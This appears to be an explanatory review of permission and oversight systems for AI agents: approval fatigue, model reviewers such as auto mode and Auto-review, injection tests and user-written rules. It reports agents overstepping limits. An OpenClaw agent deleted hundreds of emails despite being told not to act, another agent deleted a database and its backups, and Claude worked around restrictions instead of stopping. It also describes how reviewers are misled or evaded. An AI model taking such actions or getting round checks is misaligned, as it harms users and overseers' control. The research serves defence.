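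The researchers tested Hedwig on two small programming tasks with 11 file changes. They trained it on invented decisions by a cautious developer and a permissive one, and gave Claude Code written instructions describing the same two developers. A language model judged that the cautious developer would want to be asked about four of the changes, and the permissive one about none.

| System | Needed check-ins made, cautious developer | Needless check-ins, cautious | Needless check-ins, permissive |
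|---|---|---|---|
| Hedwig | 4 of 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Code with written instructions | 2 of 4 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Code failed to ask about two changes that its instructions explicitly covered, which is a good argument for enforcing such rules outside the language model. The test proves little else, and Shukla and colleagues call it illustrative. Each condition ran once, no real developers took part, and the count excluded Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts. The invented developers also meant every decision they made, so the test could not show what Hedwig would learn from someone who clicks without reading.

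### What developers weigh

Salerno and colleagues studied how real developers decide, using 18 interviews and a survey with 115 responses. Many of the factors they found correspond to terms in the rule. For example, developers consider whether a request fits the task, which is evidence about *p*. About 67% of those who answered the permission questions said they were less likely to grant a request that did not fit, and 64% checked unexpected requests more closely.

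They also consider how much damage an action could do. Nearly all (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and 77% were more careful about requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. More than 80% were more willing to grant access in a controlled environment or with clear limits. One interviewee prefers to do deletions personally and keeps backups in case of mistakes. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts state whether and how the user can reverse an action, and that they include a stronger warning or an extra confirmation if the user can't.

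Some limits did not depend on the circumstances. About 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% said they would never let it act with full administrator rights. The developer can set these limits in advance, so the system doesn't need to infer them from repeated refusals.

Just under half of respondents said they read requests carefully, while a third said they skimmed them. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another said they had three hours to deliver some work and read nothing. These accounts support the study's warning that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline, and that an adaptive system should not treat them as a stable preference.

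### What an approval is worth as training data

How serious this problem is depends on the catch rate, *d*, which is the share of unwanted actions that a user refuses. If she never refuses an action she wants, each approval multiplies the odds that the action was unwanted by 1 − *d*. Suppose there is a 10% chance that she does not want an action. If she catches every unwanted action, her approval reduces that chance to zero. If she catches 13.6% of them, her approval is almost no evidence that she wants the action, because the chance falls only to 8.8%.

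Repeated approvals can be even more misleading. A system that treated 20 approvals as independent judgements, each with a 13.6% catch rate, would cut the odds that she objects by a factor of about 19. But if she read the first prompt and clicked through the rest without reading them, the other 19 approvals add no information and don't justify any more confidence.

Users sometimes approve actions they don't want. In an experiment by Yan, one group approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions that prompts showed them. Hedwig treats an approval rate of 90% or more as a sign that a developer wants fewer check-ins, but according to Anthropic, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. By that standard, the typical user would count as wanting less oversight, whether she trusts the agent or has stopped reading the prompts.

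It is hard to tell from approvals alone whether reviewers trust an AI agent or are approving its work out of habit. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

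Yu and colleagues think habituation explains the rise in approval rates better than justified trust does, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut back most on comments. But reviewers have less to comment on when they approve a change, and the researchers had no direct measure of whether the agents' code had improved. If the code had improved, it would be sensible to approve more of it with less effort.

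A system trained on a user's approvals can also cut off the evidence that would correct it. As her attention fades, she approves more requests, so the system asks less often and she gives up control without deciding to. Once it acts without asking, she has no prompt to refuse, and an unwanted action she never notices looks the same in the record as one she welcomed.

Refusals are better evidence, because a user who clicks out of habit usually clicks "Allow", but their scope is still unclear. After one of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still staying within the limits. A user who denies access to a password file may object to that one file or to any method that needs her password. If the system assumes she meant only the file, it may do something she meant to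 forbid.

These differences are a reason to make a policy easier to tighten than to loosen. It could become stricter automatically after a refusal or a reversed action, but more permissive only when the user agrees to a rule that she can read and later withdraw. It could also give more weight to answers the user seems to have thought about. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, so approving a plan probably involves more thought than approving a command, although a plan also contains more to disagree with.

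To judge how far to trust a user's approvals, a system needs to estimate how often she catches unwanted actions. It could occasionally ask her to approve a plainly unwanted action that it would never carry out, even if she approved it, as Anthropic did with its testers. Some users would resent being tested, and each test would use up a little more of the attention it was meant to measure.

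## Coding agents whose actions a second model approves

When users stop reading permission prompts, a reviewing model can make the decisions instead. Anthropic's Claude Code now offers this in a setting called auto mode, and OpenAI's Codex does in one called Auto-review. In both, the reviewing model follows the company's written instructions and compares the agent's proposed action with what the user has asked for. It does not try to predict the user's answer from her past ones.

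Both companies argue that without a second model, an agent's actions often wouldn't get careful human review. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and that 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions that run programs. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its staff had pre-approved every command starting with "python", which covers almost any program an agent might write.

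### How auto mode decides

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an optional preview. On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans, and in late October Anthropic began extending it to most Claude apps. According to Anthropic's documentation, recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan unless a setting overrides this.

Each proposed action goes through these steps:

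1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and a narrow allow rule (for one test command, say) lets it run. Auto mode suspends allow rules that are broad enough to let almost any code run.
2. If no rule applies, the agent may read files and edit those inside the project folder without review. There are exceptions for some protected files, and Claude Code asks the user the first time the agent wants to read something outside the folder.
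3. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewing model, including shell commands and calls to outside services. In the first stage the model answers only yes or no, under instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the first stage flags the action, the model examines the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.
5. If the model blocks the action, the agent gets a reason and can try another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

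Project edits are exempt because programmers usually keep earlier versions of their files and can undo a bad change.

The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) explains that an agent might otherwise persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved something earlier. Text planted in a file could also mislead the reviewer. When Anthropic included this material, the reviewer became worse at catching overreach. A version that received only the agent's actions wrongly approved the fewest actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

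The restriction also hides useful facts from the reviewer. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job abc123, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job ID or guessed it. Anthropic has since given the reviewer a few facts from sources Anthropic trusts. For example, when a command could discard unsaved work, Claude Code first checks whether there is any and tells the reviewer.

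The reviewer's instructions treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, "Clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not as permission to make the fix.

A user can tighten these limits more easily than she can loosen them. If she writes "don't push", the reviewer should block every attempt to upload code until she lifts the ban. But writing "you can force-push" is not enough to allow force-pushing, which overwrites a project's shared history. She has to name the branch, and her approval normally covers only one action. Her ban on pushing exists only in the conversation, so it can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long session. A deny rule that she writes herself is not lost this way.

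### Rare dangers and false alarms

Anthropic published its first test results with the preview. The tests used 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real cases of overreach, and 1,000 invented attempts to send data where it should not go.

| | False denials, real actions | False grants, real overreach | False grants, invented data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
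| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

What these rates mean for a user depends on how often agents attempt something dangerous. Suppose that 20 actions in every 10,000 are dangerous (an assumed figure):

| | Dangerous actions blocked | Dangerous actions allowed | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 18.7 | 1.3 | 848 | 2% |
| Both stages | 16.6 | 3.4 | 40 | 29% |

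The second stage lets about two more dangerous actions through and avoids about 800 false alarms. Even so, roughly seven blocks in ten would be mistakes. In general, if a share *r* of actions is dangerous, *g* is the rate of false grants and *f* the rate of false denials, the share of blocks that are justified is

*r*(1 − *g*) / [*r*(1 − *g*) + (1 − *r*)*f*]

If only two actions in 10,000 were dangerous, this share would fall to 4%. Claude Code lists blocked actions so that the user can still approve them. A user who finds mostly harmless actions on that list may become habituated again and start approving them without reading them.

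After most false denials, the agent finds another way, so the usual result is one more attempt. False grants matter more, and the 17% figure for them is imprecise. It corresponds to about nine misses among 52 cases. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%, or between two and six of the 20 dangerous actions in the example. The 52 cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test leaves out overreach that nobody noticed.

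In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed change to shared code), and the reviewer treated this as permission for a force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed the problems it caused elsewhere. It describes auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who skip all checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who reads every prompt carefully.

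### Review at the edge of a sandbox

Codex relies more on a sandbox. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex runs commands on the user's computer, within limits on file and network access that the user controls. By default, the agent can read files, change those in a chosen folder and run local commands, but it cannot use the network. It needs permission for anything else.

Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, gives those decisions to a separate model. The reviewer considers what the user wanted, the surroundings, the security policy and the likely effects. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the results with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

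| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Approved by Auto-review | 713 |
| Denied, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Auto-review interrupted someone for only three of the 720 actions outside the sandbox, all of which would have caused interruptions under manual approval. OpenAI therefore says that sessions stop for people roughly 200 times less often with Auto-review.

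The sandbox handles about 93% of the actions without review. Ordinary code enforces the sandbox's limits, so persuasive text cannot change them. An agent can still damage the files it is allowed to edit, and Auto-review will not detect the damage. Claude Code also has an optional sandbox, which users can combine with auto mode.

Auto-review approves about 99% of the requests it receives, more than the 97% of prompts that Claude Code's users approve. OpenAI measured the 99.1% figure on requests that its own staff had approved, so it shows that the model rarely blocks actions that people would approve. It doesn't show that those actions were safe, since some of the staff probably approved requests without reading them.

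Tests with known dangers are more informative. Auto-review denied 90.3% of invented cases of overreach and falsely granted the other 9.7%. It also denied 99.3% of cases where planted text tried to make the agent run outside code, leak secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues added cases of deletion and tampering, the denial rate fell to 90.2%. They say the model allowed most of the extra cases because those cases were not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed.

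If Auto-review catches 90.3% of dangerous requests and all seven denials in the snapshot were justified, it would have wrongly approved about one dangerous request besides those seven in the 10,000 actions. But real overreach may be harder to spot than invented cases. Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of the real overreach in its tests and 5.7% of the invented data leaks, although these were also different kinds of danger.

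People and models testing Auto-review for OpenAI found ways to mislead it into approving commands, so Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee. They also do not present it as a defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

Both systems depend on how the agent responds to a block. They tell it the reason so that it can look for a safer route, which it often finds. But *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. A limit on repeated denials gives some protection because it eventually stops the agent or brings the user back in.

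### People and a model judging the same commands

Anthropic's main evidence for making auto mode the default comes from its experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom a research vendor hired to work on code in a prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

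The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same ones. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, from which the other figures follow:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this experiment, the testers added almost nothing to the model's judgement. They refused only 5% of the commands that the model missed. If either a tester or the model could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%.

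The testers' catch rate also fell as prompts accumulated, to about 5% after 50 or more, while the model's rate stayed level. At that point, many prompts to the testers would fail the expected-cost rule.

These figures may not apply directly to ordinary users. Anthropic paid for the study and had an interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them, and a developer who could lose their own database may read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual. Each tester also met only one planted command, so the results give little information about how much individuals differ. The decline comes from comparing different people at different points in a session, and those who had clicked through 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start.

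The comparison also covers only dangerous commands. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the 89% figure is hard to interpret without a false denial rate. Auto mode's false denial rate of 0.4% was measured on an earlier version and a different set of actions.

More importantly, the experiment tested whether people and the model could recognise danger, and a clearly dangerous command looks wrong whoever the user is. The testers were doing assigned work, so they had few personal wishes for the model to misread. Misreading consent was the model's main weakness in Anthropic's earlier tests.

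Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting data from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users had chosen the mode themselves, and some go back to manual approval for their riskiest work. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the software company Gusto describes leaving auto mode and checking each action by hand whenever he works on live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions would contain more serious accidents even if people reviewed actions just as well as auto mode does.

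Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run a separate test of planted instructions. None of 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But without auto mode, an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the test is better evidence of the models' resistance than of the reviewer's effectiveness. Auto-review made a larger difference, since 19.03% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol without it. OpenAI has since released a new version. The developer Simon Willison, who had predicted a security disaster involving coding agents in 2026, wrote on his blog that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation.

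Users reject 3% of individual prompts but 39% of plans, which suggests that human review may still work for plans. A plan describes what the agent means to achieve, so the user can compare it with what she wanted, while a prompt shows one command out of context. When a user approves a plan in Claude Code, the first option she normally sees also switches the session to auto mode, where a second model reviews the individual commands.

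### Requests with more than one reading

Independent researchers have tested auto mode on the kind of case where Anthropic found it weakest. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, built a benchmark, AmPermBench, from 128 ambiguous requests. In one, a user writes "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" on a shared computer system where several jobs have similar names.

The requests covered four tasks: cancelling jobs, deleting stored files, removing old branches of code and restarting services. For each task, Ji and colleagues varied three things:

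- how explicit the request was, from a direct instruction to a remark that a job "could use attention"
- how many items it might cover
- whether a mistake would affect a low-impact system or an important one

A fixed rule then determined which items the user's words covered, and any action on another item counted as unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the requests in closed environments with simulated tools and attempted 253 actions that changed something.

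| Actions | False grants | False denials |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the reviewing model judged | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 file edits that it did not judge | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

The last row follows from leaving edits inside the project unreviewed. That is reasonable for program code, but some project folders also hold files that control running services or list stored data. A change to one of those files can take effect before anyone looks at it.

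The middle row is more worrying because the reviewing model evaluated these actions and still allowed most of the unsafe ones. Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81% with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden items side by side. One task, deleting stored files, produced 78 of the 115 false grants, and without it the rate would be 64%. They tested one agent model and the April version of auto mode, which Anthropic has since changed. Another Claude model judged which actions were unsafe, though a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44.

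Some of the false denials are debatable too. The benchmark treats "my stale job could use attention" as permission to cancel the job. Anthropic's instructions tell the reviewer to be conservative about vague remarks, so Anthropic may have intended the reviewer to block that action.

When a request concerned an important system, false grants fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but false denials rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. The model was more cautious but not much better at telling permitted actions from forbidden ones. It was also more likely to miss an unsafe action when the request named a single item than when it covered a wide range, although the mix of tasks explains part of this. Ji and colleagues suspect that the model bases its decisions on how much an action would affect, when it should check whether the user authorised that particular target. This fits Anthropic's own finding that the reviewer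 usually identifies the danger but misjudges whether the user consented.

*Ajar* (2026), which compares several defences for agents, found that auto mode allowed every tested call whose instruction appeared in the user's message. This largely follows from the design, because an explicit request is the best evidence of consent that the reviewer has. But it also means that auto mode gives little protection to a user who asks for something without understanding what it will do.

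### Effects that a command does not show

A reviewer can also fail because the command itself reveals too little. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", a common command for removing leftover files. What it deletes depends on a file in the project, so the same command might delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another.

The Caper system runs a coding agent's command before a second model decides whether to approve it. Caper first saves a copy of the agent's environment and switches off the network, then runs the command. It gives the reviewing model a short report of which files changed, which sensitive files the command read and whether it tried to connect to anything. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why the command was rejected.

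Wu, Chen and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks where an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. They paired each task with a harmless version that had the same request and command.

| Reviewer | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | None |
| Auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's model without the report | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Caper | 7.8% | 1.0% |

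The third row shows why stricter instructions would not solve the problem. Without the report, the model could prevent much of the harm only by also blocking most of the harmless twins. The report let it tell most of the harmful and harmless cases apart.

On a broader set of 682 tasks, which did not focus on hidden damage, the differences were smaller. Harm occurred in 19.7% of tasks without review, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper. The researchers ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the reviewer and a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent, so these figures do not measure auto mode as Anthropic's customers use it.

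The trial run added only about half a second to commands that Caper allowed. The method does not suit every action. Caper can restore files, but it could not recall an email or reverse a payment, so it has to keep the trial run off the network. A command may also behave differently the next time it runs.

### Who can settle what the user meant

Even with better information about an action's effects, a reviewing model still has to determine whether the user consented to it. Wang and colleagues argue that a model cannot do this alone, because intent can come only from the user. The model has to compare each action with her request, which is rarely precise. If she writes "Fix this bug", for example, she hasn't specified which files are off limits. Other missing facts, such as how much risk she accepts, may exist only in her head. A more capable model might guess these facts better, but it would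 still be working without information that only she can provide.

They add that whoever can manipulate the agent may also be able to manipulate the reviewer, since both are language models. A rule the user states directly requires no guessing, and ordinary code can enforce it. They also report that none of the 21 products they surveyed had adopted a model that checks actions against the user's intent.

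That last argument is now outdated. Their survey ran to April 2026, when auto mode, whose instructions include rules for judging what the user authorised, was already available as a preview. It is now a default. Both companies keep other safeguards, including user rules, sandboxes and a return to human approval, so neither relies on a model alone. The argument about manipulation also needs qualifying. Auto mode keeps the contents of files and web pages from its reviewer, which blocks the most obvious route for manipulation but cannot rule out others.

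The best reply to the central argument is that, although intent comes from the user, her answer to a prompt doesn't reliably show it. Once she has stopped reading prompts, her "yes" is very weak evidence of what she wants. Her original request, her plan and her rules are much better evidence, because she thought about them. A model that applies these faithfully may follow her wishes more closely than her own clicks do. Wang and colleagues accept much of this. They write that approval prompts turn users into "OK-button machines", and they want models to help people express what they want.

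There is still disagreement about how to handle gaps in the user's instructions, only some of which need the user to fill them. In AmPermBench, a rule could settle every case from the user's words and the list of jobs or files. The reviewer did not see that list, because auto mode hides the results of the agent's searches, so its failures do not show that only the user could have decided. Giving the reviewer a trustworthy record of who owns each job might prevent many of these failures without prompting the user.

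Other gaps concern wishes the user has never stated. A reviewer that can only allow or block has no good option in these cases, and it would do better to ask her. In the earlier example, auto mode blocked about 57 actions in 10,000. If Claude Code asked about all of them, the user would see one prompt for roughly every 180 actions and would have reason to refuse nearly a third. She would probably read these prompts more carefully than a stream of almost always harmless requests. But she would still not be asked about the three or four dangerous actions that the reviewer had wrongly treated as approved by her.

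Auto mode currently encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. When an action is blocked, Claude usually tries another approach before involving the user. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. This saves time when the request is clear, but when it is unclear, Claude can spend longer acting on a wrong guess.

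Anthropic also sets most of the standard for approval, because it wrote the reviewer's instructions and more than 20 default rules about what to block. Users and administrators can change the rules, add exceptions and list the services they trust, but many people will never open those settings. Anthropic kept the mode users had already chosen, sometimes after asking whether they wanted to switch. Users who had never chosen a mode went from approving actions themselves to having a model approve them, and learned of the change from a notice.

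Some experienced users keep certain decisions for themselves for reasons that have little to do with danger. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at the health company Garner Health, uses auto mode in every session but has configured it not to approve emails or chat messages to other people, because he does not like Claude to communicate on his behalf. He would want to see such a message first even if a reviewer correctly judged it harmless, relevant and consistent with his request, and the reviewer can follow this preference only because he wrote it down.

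## Permission rules that users write in advance

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an AI agent to review her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to." The agent deleted hundreds of messages anyway. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of the instant messages in which she ordered it to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was using and shut it down there.

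The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that people run on their own computers and connect to their email, calendar and chat. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* gives the fullest account, mostly in Yue's words. The same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent ran out of room for the conversation and condensed it, a step called compaction. She believes her instruction was lost in the process. She had also tried to delete every instruction to be proactive from the agent's settings files, and wondered whether she had missed one.

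### Why an instruction is not a boundary

A model reads an instruction in its prompt along with everything else in the conversation. It usually follows the instruction, but nothing checks each action against it. Compaction can remove the instruction, a planted message can contradict it, or the model can fail to apply it. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) mentions a coding agent that deleted a company's live database and all its backups with a single call, although its system prompt prohibited destructive operations.

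After the deletions, OpenClaw told Yue that it had saved a "hard rule" in its memory requiring it to show her a plan and get her approval before acting. But that rule was also just text for the same model to read, so it could fail in the same way.

OpenClaw's documentation describes guardrails in the system prompt as "soft guidance only". Hard enforcement comes from its tool policies, approval settings, sandbox and lists of permitted contacts. However, the sandbox is optional, and by default OpenClaw runs commands on the user's computer without asking for approval. The documentation calls this default intentional.

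### How software enforces a rule

A standing rule becomes a real boundary when ordinary code outside the model applies it. Yan built a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its tools, which works as follows:

1. When the agent connects to a service, the proxy gets the list of tools, and a language model labels each one with its consequences, such as spending money or deleting something.
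2. The user chooses allow, ask or never for each kind of consequence.
3. When the agent calls a tool, the proxy finds the rules that match the tool's labels. If several match, the strictest applies.
4. The proxy forwards the call, shows the user a permission prompt or blocks the call. If no rule matches or the label is uncertain, it shows a prompt.

With deletion set to "ask", such a proxy would have stopped Yue's agent at the first email, regardless of what compaction had removed from the conversation. This assumes that the agent could not bypass the proxy, for example by deleting the messages with a shell command.

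The labels are the weak point. Prompting the user whenever the labelling model was unsure reduced false grants only from 14% to 11%, because the model was highly confident in most of its mistakes. When Yan had the model label ten ambiguous tools ten times each, five got different action labels on different runs.

GitLab, a platform for software development, is testing a similar control. According to GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, an agent cannot see a tool set to "Always Deny", and it gets no tools if the system keeps failing to load the rules. Administrators write these rules, so a developer working with the agent may be bound by rules that someone else chose. A project can make its group's rules stricter but not looser.

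### Limiting what an approval covers

A permission rule that covers a whole tool is often too broad. For example, a user who lets an agent email a brochure to a customer has not agreed to every email it might send later.

AC4A, the checkpoint that Sharma and Grossman tested on a flight booking, limits each permission to one action on one resource. Before each call, it subtracts what the user has granted from what the call needs, and it allows the call only if nothing remains. If the agent needs to read 14 and 15 October and the user has granted only the 14th, the 15th remains, so AC4A blocks the call. Even when the check is correct, an agent may infer information it has no permission to read. For example, an agent that can read only this week's calendar may see that a meeting repeats weekly and infer part of next week's.

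*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also restricts the values an agent can pass to a tool. For example, a rule might allow Slack messages only to "alice". Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. Shi and colleagues argue that no fixed set of rules suits every task, because rules loose enough for all tasks would not stop attacks, and rules written for one task would obstruct other tasks.

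In Progent, as in Conseca, a language model writes rules from the user's request, but it also revises them as the agent learns more. Suppose a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The agent opens the email and discovers that it must post a summary to Slack. A revision to the rules takes effect automatically if it allows no calls beyond those the old rules allowed, but any expansion needs approval. If another email contains planted instructions to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, those instructions can't add permission to do so without approval.

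On AgentDojo, a standard test of such attacks, Progent cut their success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and only 6% of the revisions needed approval. Developers can have the system refuse all expansions or pass them to a person. If a person decides, the protection depends on how carefully that person reads them.

Li and colleagues' system, Conleash, describes each call by where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive and what the call does, such as reading or deleting. An approval covers a later call only if that call stays within the approved limits for all four. When the agent first searches a sales folder for prices, the user can approve one file or the whole folder. If it later searches her entire home directory, she gets a new prompt. She can also write "never" rules in her own words, and no approval overrides them.

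Li and colleagues replayed 50 real sessions from six developers. Conleash caught 278 of the 291 calls that went beyond an earlier approval, while an ordinary "Always Allow" for the whole tool caught none. The comparison favours Conleash because the researchers used its definition of a boundary to identify these calls. In a separate test, 16 people tried both kinds of prompt and chose "Always Allow" in 46.3% of their decisions when it covered a limited range of actions, and in 13.3% when it covered a whole tool.

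The same 16 people wrote 48 "never" rules, of which Conleash correctly enforced 45. The other three were too vague, like "don't touch my photos". Conleash also could not handle some clear rules. It could not express "allow for today", and it could not enforce a ban on inviting outsiders to meetings because it could not distinguish colleagues' addresses from others.

### A simulated day with 18 actions

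In August 2026, Yan tested how people without a software background use standing rules. The 113 participants, all US residents recruited through the research site UserTesting, each spent about 11 minutes supervising an imaginary assistant. It sorted their inbox and calendar in the morning, got them to the airport in the afternoon and finished their travel plans in the evening. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for these tasks, and the other seven overreached.

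Participants used one of three systems:

- **Approval of every action.** They allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Model review.** Claude Sonnet 5 had assessed each action beforehand, and the system either ran it or passed it to the participant. The model could not block anything itself.
- **Their own rules.** They chose allow, ask or never for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

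| | Approval of every action | Model review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | About 40% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt showed it | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than those with model review, but this difference was not reliable once Yan corrected for the number of comparisons. Required actions mostly went ahead in all three groups. People with rules saw about seven fewer prompts each than those who approved everything, but the time they saved was small enough to be due to chance. The saving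 would probably grow with longer use, since people write the rules only once.

The study had a single author, and the participants had no real money or data at stake. Assignment to the three groups was only partly random, because Yan later recruited extra people just for the group with its own rules. The later recruitment does not seem to have caused the result, since the gap from approving every action was larger in the original sample, at 25 points. However, only 16 people in that sample had their own rules.

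### Rules that put off the decision

Most of the rules settled nothing. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Across the 35 people, the seven overreach actions came up 245 times:

| Rule | Overreach actions covered | Went ahead | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

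Participants had approved nine tenths of the overreach that went ahead when prompted about it. If they had approved prompts as rarely as the group that saw every action, about 80 overreaching actions would have got through at the prompts instead of 133. They would then have blocked about 61% of overreach, roughly as much as that group did. Their low blocking rate therefore came mainly from how they answered prompts, not from careless "allow" rules.

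Yan did not collect participants' reasons, so the data cannot show why people with their own rules approved so much more. Selection explains a little of the difference, because anyone who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts about it. But even if every action under a "never" rule counts as a refusal and every action under an "allow" rule as an approval, participants let through 60% of overreach, still far above 40.3%. Fewer prompts can't be the whole explanation either, because the model-review group saw about as few. People may have assumed that their rules had already screened out anything dangerous.

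Model review had a similar weakness. The model correctly passed all seven overreach actions to participants, who approved them 46% of the time. Participants knew the assistant would ask when it was unsure whether an action fitted the request, so each prompt was a mild warning, yet they approved at least as often as people who were asked about everything. Blocking every action the model flagged would have stopped all the overreach, but also three necessary actions, including the ride to the airport.

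### Feeling in control

Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since a participant may welcome an action the task did not call for. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, including all 31 people whose own rules triggered a prompt about it. It is harder to explain why 74% of those asked under their own rules let the assistant read their private messages, compared with 35% of those who were asked to approve every action.

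Before the simulation, Yan asked participants how the assistant should handle two examples in each category, which gives another standard for judging the outcomes. Under their own rules, participants later saw 56 permission prompts for kinds of overreach they had said the assistant should never attempt, and they approved 24. They may have reconsidered after seeing the details, or they may have given in because the assistant had already proposed the action. Overall, outcomes under participants' own rules matched their earlier answers no better than outcomes under model review did.

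Even so, participants reported high control in all three groups, with no reliable difference between them. People with their own rules had some reason to feel in control, since they had written the rules and answered the prompts. But that feeling was little indication of how well the system kept the assistant to its task. A company that compares permission systems by asking users whether they feel in control could easily choose the one that protects them least.

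### What a rule must do to settle a decision

Only an "allow" or "never" rule settles a decision in advance, and people hesitate to choose either when a category mixes actions they want with actions they don't. In 53 of the 66 cases where participants had given different answers to a category's two examples, they chose an "ask" rule. Their caution was reasonable, because "never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions during the simulated day.

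Broad categories are only part of the explanation, though. All the assistant's attempts to access private information were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked no legitimate access, but 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". When they set their rules, they could not have known that every attempt would be overreach.

Narrower rules could have sorted most of Yan's actions correctly:

| Category | Necessary actions | Overreach | A rule that separates them |
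|---|---|---|---|
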